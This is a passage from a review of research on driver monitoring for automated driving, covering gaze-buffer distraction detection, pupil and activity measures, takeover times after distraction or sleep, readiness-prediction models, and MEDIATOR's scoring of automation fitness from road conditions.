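| Mirror | 0.8 s | none | 0.8 s |
| Screen | 0.8 s | −0.8 s | 0 s |

The buffer is empty after 4.4 seconds, although she never looked at the screen for more than one second at a time. A rule that reacted only to single glances of two or three seconds would have missed this. The buffer also catches long glances, since a single two-second look at the screen would empty it.

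When the buffer was empty, AttenD warned the driver only if the car was going faster than 50 km/h and she was not signalling, braking or steering sharply. These conditions presumably exclude many cases in which she has a good reason to look elsewhere, such as turning at a junction. If the eye tracker lost her eyes but could still follow her head, AttenD used the direction of her nose, which is a cruder measure because people can read a phone with their heads almost still.

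Kircher and colleagues tested AttenD in a Saab that seven people drove for about a month, covering 4,350 km each on average. The algorithm gave each driver an average of 564 warnings, or roughly one every 8 km, but the number varied greatly between drivers. The researchers excluded people with glasses, beards or heavy mascara because they are harder to track, but a car on sale has to work for them too.

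Kircher and colleagues checked AttenD against percent road centre, the share of gaze that falls within a small circle around the driver's most frequent gaze direction. This share was about 70% for fully attentive drivers. It had already dropped to an average of about 40% ten seconds before an AttenD warning, and it was lowest at about the moment the buffer ran out. The two measures therefore agree, but both are calculated from the same eye movements. Kircher and colleagues acknowledged that neither was established enough to serve as a reference for distraction, so their agreement does not prove that the drivers were inattentive.

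Percent road centre has one advantage over AttenD, because an unusually high value can also signal distraction. The researcher Trent Victor proposed limits at both ends. A driver counts as visually distracted if the value over a minute falls below 58%, meaning that she spends more than 25 seconds of that minute looking elsewhere. A value above 92% suggests that she is staring ahead because her mind is occupied. However, Kircher and colleagues cite averages of 70% to 80% for ordinary driving on the road but over 90% for ordinary driving in a simulator, so a normal simulator drive could come close to counting as cognitive distraction. Part of the difference may come from how each study calculated the measure.

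### How much attention does this road need?

The original AttenD uses the same two-second buffer on empty and busy motorways. Simpler detectors set a fixed limit on how long the driver may look away, usually two or three seconds. Looking away for three seconds may be dangerous on a busy motorway but harmless at a red light. Ahlström and colleagues find no explicit theoretical reason for choosing three seconds, which is a compromise between missing distraction and raising false alarms.

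A fixed definition of "ahead" causes a similar problem. Many detectors define the road as an area in front of the driver that is fixed relative to the car's interior. But a careful driver looks outside that area when she checks left and right at a crossroads or looks towards the far end of a sharp bend. Drivers who tried a MEDIATOR prototype on the road complained that it gave them distraction warnings while they waited at an intersection and checked that it was safe to cross. The project reduced the problem by adjusting the requirement to look ahead according to the type of road and data from the car's proximity sensors.

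Cabrall (2019), in *Human factors of monitoring driving automation*, argues that a monitoring system should compare the driver's attention with what the current scene demands, rather than measure attention on its own as is usual, because driving does not always require full attention. Cabrall adds that drivers stop responding to a system that alerts them needlessly.

A later version of AttenD, described in *Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* (Ahlström, Georgoulas and Kircher, 2021), applies this idea by replacing the single buffer with several, each linked to something the driver needs to watch, such as the road ahead or the mirrors. How fast each buffer drains and refills depends on the road layout and on the driving itself. For example, an on-ramp makes it more important to check the mirrors and the sides, and a driver who slows down has less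 need to check the speedometer.

If a driver passes a busy on-ramp while staring straight ahead, her buffer stays full under the original AttenD because she never looks away from the windscreen. Under the later version, the buffer for the mirrors and sides can run out, and she then counts as inattentive even though her eyes stayed on the road. This can also help the car detect some cognitive distraction, because a driver who repeatedly fails to look at things that matter may be thinking about something else.

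Ahlström, Georgoulas and Kircher demonstrated the algorithm in a simulator with 16 bus drivers. The bus docked at stops and manoeuvred in the depot by itself, and the algorithm checked that the driver was attentive before she took back control. This use suits the algorithm because a driver who is about to take over needs to have looked at particular places, and the car can check whether she has. The algorithm is harder to use on a real road because it needs information about the car's surroundings. A simulator already has that information, but a real car has to get it from digital maps and its own sensors, and the same rain that makes the automation unfit may also make those sensors less reliable.

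NHTSA compared four increasingly complex distraction detectors in a simulator and found that their performance varied with both the type of road and the distracting task. A single accuracy figure for a detector is therefore of little use without a description of the roads and tasks in the test.

### Phones, books and hands

A car can try to recognise what the driver is doing instead of inferring distraction from the eyes. Activity recognition software detects objects such as a phone, a book or a cup, and combines this information with the driver's posture and hand movements. It often compares successive video frames, because a single image may not show whether the driver is picking up a phone or putting it down.

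One of MEDIATOR's road prototypes had a camera on the dashboard for the driver's face and another below the rear-view mirror for the body. Ahlström and colleagues found that adding activity recognition to eye tracking made it easier to understand what the driver was doing. If a driver is looking down, gaze alone does not show whether she is reading a message or has dropped her sunglasses, but the second camera may. This could also help the car choose a response, since a driver holding a laptop needs time to put it away before she can steer.

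Published systems recognise activities such as phone use with average accuracies well above 90%. Hands are still difficult to track, because they change shape and objects hide them. A more basic problem is that a driver can be doing something else and still be paying attention. Most people can talk to a passenger and watch the road at once, at least when traffic is light, yet some developers count such talk as an impaired state. Ahlström and colleagues expect drivers to resist warnings that treat every activity as a fault.

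Hands on the wheel are an equally ambiguous sign of attention. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures (automation errors that produce no warning) when the Level 2 system required them to keep their hands on the wheel. Holding the wheel may therefore make drivers readier to act, but it does not show that they are watching the road, because a driver can hold the wheel with one hand while looking at a phone in the other.

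### Does a secondary task make a driver unfit?

MEDIATOR's strongest evidence that a secondary task matters comes from a simulator study by Borowsky and colleagues, in which the task lowered the probability that drivers identified a hazard from 0.91 to 0.54. The probability that they switched off the automation because of a hazard was 0.22 without the task and 0.116 with it.

These figures suggest that the task mainly stopped drivers from noticing hazards and had little effect on how they dealt with the hazards they did notice. If drivers switched off the automation only for hazards they had identified, they did so for about 21% of identified hazards with the task (0.116 ÷ 0.54) and about 24% without it (0.22 ÷ 0.91). The calculation is rough, but it supports using gaze as a marker, because noticing depends heavily on where people look.

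Connected Automated Driving's *MEDIATOR project* (2022) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 37 participants in two groups. One group drove once manually and once at Level 2, with no extra task. The other drove twice at Level 2, once with a task that needed their eyes and hands and once without. The task raised drivers' mental workload and made them less aware of hazards. How they divided their attention between the task and the road affected their chance of identifying a hazard, so two people doing the same task could differ in how safely they supervised the car.

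Drivers also gave more attention to the road in towns than on motorways, even though the researchers told them when to do the task. Outside a laboratory, people can choose when to pick up a phone, so the average risk may be smaller than in the experiment. It could equally be larger, because drivers in a simulator don't receive messages they urgently want to read.

But a secondary task can also help, as when the game Simon made drivers supervising the automation feel less sleepy. A later study, reported by Borowsky, Schwarz-Chassidim and colleagues in *Results of the MEDIATOR driving simulator evaluation studies*, found that drivers who played an audio-visual trivia game at Level 2 maintained better awareness of the situation than drivers who did not. The two groups did not differ in fatigue on either physiological measurements or questionnaires, so the game may have worked by keeping the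 drivers mentally engaged.

In *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen gave people a long simulated drive with partial automation and added secondary tasks, some related to driving and some unrelated. A task unrelated to driving reduced the usual decline in vigilance. Psychologists have two main explanations for that decline: watching for rare events uses up mental resources, or it is so dull that people disengage. An extra task should worsen the decline if depletion is the only cause, whereas a task that keeps the mind active should reduce it if disengagement is the only cause. Mishler and Chen found evidence of both, which would explain why secondary tasks help in some experiments and do harm in others.

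A car that treated every secondary task as a marker of unfitness would therefore wrongly flag a driver who was answering trivia questions while watching the road, and wrongly pass one who was bored and staring ahead. A task that needs the eyes and hands is a strong warning sign at Level 2, especially in a town. A spoken quiz on a quiet motorway is a weak sign, and after an hour of monotony it may do more good than harm. The best single indicator in these experiments is probably how the driver divides her glances between the task and the road, which a buffer measures.

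### Looking without seeing

Even a perfect eye tracker would give only indirect evidence of attention. It records where the driver looks directly but not what she sees peripherally, which helps her keep the car in its lane and notice movement at the roadside. A gaze-based detector can therefore underestimate her attention.

The opposite error, treating an inattentive driver as attentive, is more dangerous. People do not process everything they look at, so a driver may look straight at a cyclist without noticing him. Researchers can test for this in a simulator. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, recorded where people looked and then gave them a surprise test on which roadside billboards they had passed. A car cannot give its driver such a test, so its monitor cannot directly measure whether he noticed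 what he looked at.

Gaze data also cannot easily show whether the information a driver gathered was relevant or sufficient for the situation. Ahlström and colleagues conclude that a distraction detector should never rely on single glances alone, but should also consider the driver's recent glances and the surrounding traffic. This improves the estimate but doesn't remove the uncertainty, because a driver can keep looking in the right places while thinking about something else.

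Automation makes gaze harder to interpret. A driver who steers by hand has to keep looking at the road ahead to guide the wheel, but once the car steers, she is free to look around. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025) cites studies of hands-off Level 2 driving in which people's gaze spread more widely, with less attention to the centre of the road and fewer glances at areas critical to safety. The drop in safety-critical glances suggests that many drivers do not use their spare capacity to search for hazards, although a wider spread of gaze could in principle mean that they do. Either way, gaze limits derived from manual driving may not suit a driver whose car is steering.

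### Hazards in hands-off driving

Lee and colleagues tested how hands-off driving affects hazard perception. Forty-eight people drove through a simulated town four times, manually and with hands-off Level 2 automation, by day and after dark. Each drive included six events, such as a pedestrian walking out of an alley. In three events the danger became real, for example when the pedestrian stepped into the road. In the other three it did not, for example when the pedestrian stopped half a metre short of the road. Participants knew that the automation could not respond to hazards.

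When driving manually, most people acted before a potential hazard became an actual one, but with automation they tended to react only afterwards. Some may have noticed the pedestrian later, while others may have seen him in good time and waited. The researchers had asked participants to keep the automation on as much as possible, which could have encouraged waiting. A monitoring system may not be able to distinguish a driver who sees a pedestrian and waits from one who sees him and prepares to brake, because their gaze records may be the same.

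Darkness separately made drivers slower to detect hazards and less likely to react to them, particularly when pedestrians approached from the left. All the sessions took place during the day, so sleepiness is an unlikely explanation. An infrared camera can track a driver's eyes almost as well at night as by day, but the driver learns less from each glance at a dark pavement. A detector meant to judge whether the driver has seen enough would have to allow for that.

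Lee and colleagues note that earlier simulator experiments found no major difference in hazard perception between manual and Level 2 driving. In one 40-minute experiment, overall performance was similar but declined more steeply at Level 2. Participants reported hazards by pressing a button, which reminded them to keep searching and did not require them to act on what they saw. Lee and colleagues instead measured driving responses such as braking and steering, which may be why they found a larger effect.

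### Mental load in the pupil

Gaze direction reveals little about thought, so researchers have looked for other signs in the eye. Pupils widen with mental effort, through brain systems that also regulate arousal, and a camera that already tracks the eyes may be able to measure pupil size too. *Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control* (Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulator with 38 drivers and an infrared driver-monitoring camera.

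Each person took two drives of about 35 minutes, which alternated between short periods of manual driving and about two minutes of hands-off Level 2 automation. On one drive, they also did a memory task during the automated periods. They listened to a series of digits and kept repeating the one they had heard two digits earlier, which adds cognitive load but leaves the eyes and hands free. Each automated period ended with a takeover request, and the car in front braked sharply in four of the ten cases on each drive.

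Average pupil diameter was a reliable sign that a driver was doing the memory task, but variation in diameter was not. Average diameter may therefore help a car detect cognitive load. However, Goodridge and colleagues found only limited evidence that pupil widening after a takeover request, or pupil fluctuations before it, predicted how quickly the driver would react.

Drivers whose pupils were already wide before the request showed less widening in response to it, even when the researchers corrected for regression to the mean. A weak response might therefore mean that a driver barely registered the request, or only that she was already thinking hard when it came. A car would need to have measured the pupil before the request to tell these apart.

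This method will be difficult to use on the road because pupils also respond to light. Goodridge and colleagues kept the simulated daylight constant, but real drivers pass through tunnels, shade and headlight glare. Sleepiness also complicates the method. In the Swedish motorway study, drivers had smaller pupils at Level 2, where they were also slightly sleepier. If a tired driver is also doing something mentally demanding, the two effects could partly cancel out, and her pupils could look normal.

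It is also uncertain how much cognitive load affects safety. Goodridge and colleagues cite several experiments in which it did not slow drivers' braking or steering to avoid an obstacle, possibly because a rapidly approaching car triggers an almost automatic response. In one experiment, however, drivers under load took longer to cross into the next lane after they began to steer, perhaps because a lane change requires checking several places and making a decision. A driver deep in thought might therefore brake in time for the car in front but handle a more complicated takeover badly.

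## How long does a driver need to take over, and can the car predict how well it will go?

Takeover time is how long a driver takes to regain control after a takeover request, and takeover quality is how well she then drives. Researchers start timing at the request but stop at different points. A driver who is reading looks up, puts the book down, returns her hands to the wheel and then steers or brakes. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) stop timing at her first conscious input. Researchers usually identify this input by a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer it to the moment her hands reach the wheel, because the time drivers take to reach the wheel varies little between situations and the movement may be mostly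 reflex.

Takeover quality has no agreed measure. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how a takeover went, including collisions, lane position, peak acceleration, heart rate and the driver's own ratings. One common indicator is the minimum time to collision, which is the lowest time to collision during the takeover. For example, a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. A driver can keep the minimum high by braking so hard that she endangers the car behind, so a high minimum doesn't always mean the takeover was safe.

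### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, tested drivers in a situation where a quick response could easily be the wrong one. The simulated car was driving itself at 110 km/h in the right-hand lane when the car in front moved left and revealed a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. The takeover request came at that moment. Two cars were approaching from behind in the left-hand lane at 120 km/h. Both were visible in the mirror at first, but three seconds later the nearer one was in the blind spot.

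Imagine two drivers who each have to take over 244 metres before an obstacle. One steers left after a second without checking her mirrors and hits the nearer of two passing cars. The other looks around for three seconds, then brakes and changes lanes after both cars have passed. The second driver's takeover time is three times as long, but her takeover is much better. Her car travels only 92 metres in those three seconds, so she could still stop before the obstacle by braking at about 3 m/s², much more gently than in an emergency stop.

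In the experiment, 50 of the 113 drivers crashed, most often into the nearer of the two fast cars. Of the 63 who didn't crash, 41 stopped or slowed down a lot and then changed lanes behind the second car.

*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found a similar pattern. Shorter takeover times went with harsher acceleration, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes. This does not prove that responding quickly causes crashes. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) points out that short times typically occur in urgent situations, which may call for an evasive manoeuvre anyway.

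The speed and quality of a takeover also seem to depend on different things. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) analysed 466 simulator takeovers by 57 drivers. Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster, especially in their reflexive reactions. Quality depended more on spare capacity, which is the driver's capability minus the demands of the task. A driver may therefore know what is happening and react at once, yet have too little spare capacity to complete a difficult lane change well. Much of the data on awareness and capacity came from questionnaires completed after each takeover, so drivers may have rated both more highly when the takeover went well.

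### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis is a useful benchmark because it covers 129 studies, with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times from different experimental conditions. Those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it reflects how long they chose to take as well as how fast they could respond.

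The table shows what Zhang and colleagues' statistical model predicts when one condition at a time differs from the baseline. In the baseline, a car at Level 3 or above gives an audible request to take over in an urgent situation, typically with a collision due within eight seconds. The driver is doing a visual task without holding a device and does not have to consider other traffic.

| Condition | Predicted mean takeover time |
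|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| Driver has to consider other road users | 2.58 s |
| Driver has no visual task | 1.95 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |
| Request has no sound | 2.66 s |
| Request has sound and vibration | 1.80 s |
| Car is at Level 2 | 1.62 s |

Holding a device adds about 26% to the takeover time, and other road users add about 20%. These effects multiply, so a driver holding a phone in traffic would take about 3.25 seconds. Experiments that compared the two conditions directly found a larger effect for handheld devices, 1.33 seconds on average. One reason is that moving the arms back to the controls can take longer than noticing and understanding the request.

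Practice also has a strong effect. Drivers responded about one second faster in their second takeover of an experiment than in their first. In 92 of the 129 studies, each participant went through several conditions, so the published averages probably understate how long an unpractised driver needs. Age had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may make up for slower reactions by driving more cautiously and taking over promptly even when they do not have to.

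The evidence on traffic and urgency conflicts. The review of 51 studies found shorter takeover times in heavier traffic and 37% longer times after urgent requests, the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' results. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than comparisons between experiments, which may differ in many other ways. Liang and colleagues cite one experiment in which young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, which supports Zhang and colleagues on traffic. Both traffic effects could be real, since heavy traffic may keep drivers more alert before the request but give them more to check after it.

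### The slowest drivers

Takeover times are right-skewed, with most drivers responding near the typical time and a few taking much longer, so the average is a poor guide to how much time a car should allow. Zhang and colleagues also found that conditions with a longer average takeover time usually had a wider spread (the correlation between mean and standard deviation was 0.82).

In one study in Liang, Calvert and van Lint's review, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to respond to a request that was not urgent, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common right-skewed shape, about one driver in 20 would take longer than 7.8 seconds and one in 100 longer than 10.3 seconds. Some of them would probably have responded faster to an urgent request. But published averages leave out drivers who never respond,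 and these are the most dangerous cases. For such reasons, Zhang and colleagues say their meta-analysis cannot establish what time budget is safe.

### How much time to offer

Many experiments have given drivers a time budget of seven seconds, although some researchers who tested it doubted that it was enough. In the studies Liang and colleagues list, recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds, but the researchers tested different situations and judged success differently. One group looked for a safe and efficient budget and accepted 10 seconds, while another asked older people, who preferred 45 seconds to 15.

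Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict the takeover time and add a buffer. Takeover times averaged 2.65 seconds, and subtracting them from the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. Almost 70% of the recommended time therefore comes after the driver's first input, while she steadies the car and completes the manoeuvre. Even if the car predicted the time of that first input perfectly, it would still have to estimate most of the time she needs.

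A longer budget is not always better, because a driver who gets a request long before she can see a reason for it may treat it as a false alarm. The review therefore predicts that outcomes will improve as the budget grows and then slowly decline. This curve is qualitative, and nobody has yet measured where it peaks for different drivers and situations.

The buffer also has to suit the hazard. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), drivers in a simulator took over when a pedestrian appeared unexpectedly or a crash blocked the road. The manoeuvre lasted about 15 seconds for the pedestrian and about 9 seconds for the crash. Drivers also braked harder for the pedestrian, averaging 3.3 m/s² compared with 2.1 m/s² for the crash. They did each takeover with no other task, during a conversation and with a memory task, and neither task significantly changed how long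 the manoeuvre took.

That result does not show that distraction is harmless. Neither task was like reading or holding a phone, the activities that slowed drivers in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis. Participants also rated the drives with the memory task as less mentally demanding than those without a task, the opposite of what Azimi and colleagues had expected, so the task may not have been as demanding as intended. The study therefore gives stronger evidence for an effect of the hazard than against an effect of the driver's state.

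### Takeovers after sleep

Drivers need minutes to take over comfortably after sleeping. *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode* (Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues, 2025) measured how long people took to switch off the automation, with no time pressure, after an alarm woke them from a nap. Across 33 simulator drives by nine people, the average was 1.5 minutes and the maximum about 3.5 minutes. Both are far longer than the ten seconds usual at Level 3.

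Drivers can take over much sooner than this, but they drive badly. Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021), in *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, tested 31 drivers in a simulator, both when they were alert and after brain recordings confirmed they were in stable sleep. Those who took control 15 seconds after waking made more errors. Their lane keeping was much worse for the first three minutes and then recovered quickly, but their speed remained less steady for at least ten minutes.

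Airlines use a method developed by NASA that limits pilots' naps to 40 minutes so that they do not reach deep sleep. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic naps in automated driving*, tested nap limits on 24 people who had been asked to sleep no more than four hours the night before. The participants had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to nap during automated simulator drives and then drove through a town. Takeover times increased with the length of the nap, but driving errors did not. Drivers made more errors when they woke from stable or deep sleep, and when deep sleep made up more of the nap. The researchers concluded that the 40-minute rule does not suit driving and that a driver monitoring system should track sleep stages instead.

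Takeover time can be misleading here too. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) analysed the same experiment further in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, and report that takeover times rose most clearly after the lightest stage of sleep. Drivers made more errors after the deeper stages, but the increase in their takeover times was not statistically significant. A car that judged drivers by takeover time could therefore miss those about to drive worst.

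Heart rate could also be misleading. Drivers who woke from the deeper sleep stages had slow brain activity, which indicates low alertness, but their hearts beat faster, possibly from the stress of having to act at once. A monitor that treated a faster heartbeat as a sign of alertness could classify a half-asleep driver as ready. Tomzig and colleagues advise against waking drivers from these stages. If the car has to, they recommend giving drivers enough time to recover.

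A car also has to distinguish sleep from rest. According to heise online's *Eyes closed in the autonomous car*, German researchers found that a driver resting with her eyes closed was ready to take over after about ten seconds, while one who had slept needed at least two minutes. Current cars cannot reliably tell the two apart. The researchers are training software to do this from posture and small movements, which an ordinary cabin camera can detect, using brain recordings as a reference.

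### Predicting readiness from what the car can observe

To choose when to send a takeover request, a car would have to predict how the takeover will go before it begins. Researchers have tried many inputs, including the surrounding traffic, the automation's own data, and the driver's history, hands and feet, gaze, and physiological signals. Liang and colleagues consider the evidence strongest for data on the driving situation, data from the automation, and sensors in the wheel and pedals. They rate gaze inconsistently, listing it as "emerging" in their comparison of inputs but describing it in their text as consistently validated and ready for use.

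The models also differ in what they learn to predict. In 2019 Deo and Trivedi trained a neural network suited to sequences on experts' ratings of how ready drivers looked, and used it to estimate an "observable readiness index" from video of the driver. DeepTake, a 2021 model by Pakdamanian and colleagues, tried to predict the takeover itself, including whether the driver would intervene, how soon and how well. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) puts its accuracy at up to 83–96%. However, DeepTake relied partly on wearable sensors, which few drivers would want to wear on every trip.

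A more recent model needs only cameras. Rezaei and Azarmi (2025), in *Driver-Net*, filmed 30 drivers in a simulator from the front, from the side and over the shoulder. Their software measures head angle, body posture and hand position relative to the wheel. A neural network combines these measurements with features it extracts directly from the last 1.6 seconds of video, then classifies the driver as ready or not ready. Used alone, head angle was 43% accurate, hand position 69% and body posture 71%. The three together reached 87%, and the full model 95%.

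That 95% measures how well the model matched the judgements of two experts, who watched each clip and decided whether the driver looked ready in its last frame, about two seconds after a takeover request. Nobody checked those judgements against how well the driver then drove. The model also appears to use video from after the request, so it could help a car decide whether to release control, but not when to send the request.

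The choice of test data makes the accuracy harder to interpret. Rezaei and Azarmi trained the model on 1,222 videos, about half of which showed a ready driver, and tested it on 398. Their reported totals imply that only about 41 of the test videos showed a ready driver, so always answering "not ready" would have been about 90% accurate. A second test is more convincing. They divided all the videos into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. The model was again 95% accurate, compared with 60% for always answering "not ready".

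Even this test does not show how well the model would work for a new driver. Rezaei and Azarmi do not mention separating the data by driver, so the same 30 people probably appeared in both the training and the test data. Differences between people strongly affected accuracy in the fatigue studies, and they may well matter here too, since people differ in how they sit and hold the wheel.

Models that predict the outcome of a takeover tend to score lower than those that predict an expert's opinion of the driver. Schnebelen and colleagues cite one that used pupil measurements to classify takeovers as safe or unsafe with 82% accuracy, and another that used gaze and physiological data to classify them as good or bad with 84% accuracy. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* cites a study that limited its prediction window to three seconds and achieved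 an F1 score of only 64% on one measure. The paper argues that the driver's mental state changes rapidly just after a handover, in ways that the training data may not cover. Most models cannot adapt, because their training ends before they are used.

### Are some people better at taking over?

Schnebelen and colleagues tested whether stable personal abilities affect takeovers. Besides driving in the simulator, participants did nine tests of attention, coordination and mental control. In one of these, the Corsi task, they watched squares light up on a grid and then repeated the sequence from memory. Together with age and driving experience, the tests gave 15 measures for each person.

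The researchers used logistic regression to predict which drivers would avoid a collision. They compared all 32,767 possible combinations of the 15 measures, fitting a model for each combination to all but one driver and testing it on the driver left out, in turn for every driver. The best model used five measures and was right for 80 of the 113 drivers (71%), compared with 56% for always predicting that the driver would avoid a collision. It correctly predicted 30 of the 50 collisions, and wrongly predicted collisions for 13 of the 63 drivers who avoided one.

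Spatial working memory, measured by the Corsi task, was the strongest predictor of avoiding a collision. Remembering two more squares in the task raised the odds of success by about 56%, which would improve an even chance to about 61%. This makes sense because drivers had only about five seconds to find the approaching cars and keep track of them. Better hand-eye coordination and more kilometres driven per year also helped.

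Drivers who were better at suppressing distractions and stopping an action crashed more often. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have concentrated so hard on the text they were reading that switching their attention back to the road was harder. The researchers did not record eye movements, so this explanation is untested.

These results need confirmation with new drivers. The researchers tried 32,767 models on the same 113 people, so the best one owes some of its success to chance. They tested the final model by shuffling its data 10,000 times, and no shuffled version did as well. But as they describe it, they shuffled only the five measures they had already chosen, so the test did not account for chance in choosing them. In separate comparisons of drivers who crashed and drivers who did not, the difference in working memory was no longer significant after correction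 for the number of tests.

Even if the finding holds, a car could make little use of it. A driver might agree to take a memory test once, but her score would not show whether she was asleep or holding a phone when the car needed her to take over. The model would also give many false alarms in easier situations. If only 10 of 1,000 takeovers ended in a crash and the model's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 6 of the 10 drivers who crashed and about 204 of the 990 who did not.

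### From the simulator to one driver on the road

Most of these findings come from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis used a real car. Takeover times did not differ significantly between basic and advanced simulators, but drivers may feel less urgency in any simulator because they cannot get hurt. Zhang and colleagues think the direction of an effect may carry over to real driving even if the number of seconds does not. Using a handheld phone, for example, probably slows drivers in both settings, but a threshold in seconds would need testing in real cars.

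The largest set of real-world figures in Liang and colleagues' review covers 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. They took 1.14 seconds on average, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. This is weak evidence that real drivers need less time, because the manufacturers' figures probably come from trained test drivers who were watching the road, unlike an owner who is reading while the car drives at Level 3.

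Current models' predictions for an individual driver are too uncertain to justify a short time budget. If a car wrongly predicts that a driver will be fast, she may run out of time, whereas the opposite error gives her a few more seconds than she needs. It is therefore safer to use a prediction to lengthen the usual budget than to shorten it. The most useful adjustments need little precision. A car can send the request a second or two earlier if it detects a phone in the driver's hand, and it has to allow minutes if it detects that she is asleep.

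## What counts as degraded automation, and can the car predict where it will occur?

An estimate that the driver needs ten seconds to take over is of little use unless the car can also estimate how long its automation can handle the driving. Driver fatigue and distraction have known markers and methods of measurement, but Mano and colleagues, in a 2021 report for the MEDIATOR project, found no established method for assessing automation fitness. The project therefore had to define degraded automation before trying to predict it.

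### Overrides, shutdowns and crashes

Mano and colleagues define automation performance as degraded if the driver switches the automation off or overrides it because its actions seem wrong, if the automation shuts down or goes into a fallback because of its own quality checks, or if it causes a crash.

Suppose the automation follows an old lane marking towards a barrier at roadworks. If the software detects a conflict between the old and new markings and switches itself off, the log records a shutdown. If it doesn't detect the conflict and stays on, the driver may grab the wheel, and the log records an override. If she is looking away, the car may crash. If the old marking bends away from the barrier in time, the log records nothing, although the automation steered just as badly.

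The definition therefore leaves out silent failures that end well, which other researchers try to find from sensor data or from the uncertainty of the automation's models. Its advantage is that a car can log overrides, shutdowns and crashes fairly easily. The driver's reason for an override is harder to log, so somebody has to decide whether she was correcting the automation, for example by steering away from a barrier, or just steering towards her exit.

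### Factors come before markers

By the time a driver overrides the automation, it is too late to plan a handover, so MEDIATOR based its predictions on factors, the conditions that degrade automation performance. According to Mano and colleagues, a factor exposes a limitation of the automation and lowers the quality of the information passed between its components. This adds uncertainty, which at some point makes the automation unfit. For example, low sun might wash out the camera image so that the software cannot locate the lane reliably, and the car drifts until the driver takes the wheel.

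Automation can degrade because of external factors, such as bad weather, dense traffic and roadworks, or internal factors, such as a faulty sensor. A car can forecast many external factors from a map or an online service, some many minutes ahead. It can measure internal factors while driving, for example by checking how reliably it detects the lane, but a sensor may fail without warning.

Connected Automated Driving's *MEDIATOR behind the scenes* (2022) describes how the project gathered data on the external factors. Software matches the car's GPS position to a digital map to find the road type, speed limit, number of lanes and distance to features such as slip roads, tunnels and roundabouts. It also uses the position to query web services about accidents, roadworks, congestion and often the weather.

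Christoph and colleagues also wanted the assessment to include the reason for any degradation. They suggested using what the automation detects around the car to improve the driver's situation awareness. If the car can tell the driver that roadworks are the reason for a handover, she knows what to look for when she looks up.

### A scale based on deactivations

MEDIATOR planned to score automation fitness by how often the automation shuts down or drivers override it in given conditions. Fewer of these events per unit of time mean a higher score. The time to unfitness is the time until the predicted score first falls below a cut-off.

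Suppose a car records 4 overrides and shutdowns in 40 hours on dry motorways, and 6 in 3 hours of heavy rain. The rates are 0.1 and 2 per hour, so heavy rain gets a much lower score. If that score is below the cut-off and a weather service forecasts heavy rain on the route in eight minutes, the time to unfitness is eight minutes.

This method needs a lot of driving in each set of conditions. If the same car spends one hour in snow without an override or a shutdown, its measured rate is zero, but the true rate could still be as high as three per hour at the usual 95% confidence level. Rare conditions may be both the hardest for the automation and the ones with the least data.

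### A score for each stretch of road

MEDIATOR tested a simpler version on public roads. De Campos, Knauss and colleagues (2024) describe this system, Automation State Estimation, in *Towards self-aware vehicle automation for improved usability and safer automation mediation*. They installed it in a research car based on the Volvo XC90. The car's automation was Pilot Assist, the Level 2 system used in the Swedish sleepiness study.

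The researchers treated Pilot Assist as a black box, because engineers who add a monitoring system often have no access to the logic of the automation it monitors. They drove a route of about 60 km for 20 hours in total and recorded when Pilot Assist was available. The route included a motorway, rural roads, town streets, roundabouts, roadworks and stretches with worn or missing lane markings. They drove mostly in dry weather and light traffic, with a small amount of driving in rain and at rush hour.

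The team then labelled the recordings and looked for correlations between the conditions and Pilot Assist's availability. They started with every type of condition in which the system had been available at least once. They excluded urban roads, even though Pilot Assist might be available there, because they considered towns too complex for it to drive in safely.

The researchers used the data and engineering judgement to give each condition a coefficient from 0 (automation ruled out) to 1 (no effect).

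| Condition | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Main motorway or rural road, clear weather, free-flowing traffic, little or no curvature | 1.0 |
| Ambiguous lane markings | 0.99 |
| Intersection, or left or right lane marking missing | 0.98 |
| Light rain, congestion, or slow traffic after an incident | 0.83 |
| Roadworks or heavy rain | 0.75 |
| Sharp curve | 0.5 |
| Urban road, motorway link road, change of road at a junction, roundabout, or centre lane marking missing | 0 |

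The automation score is five times the product of all the coefficients that apply:

score = 5 × x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

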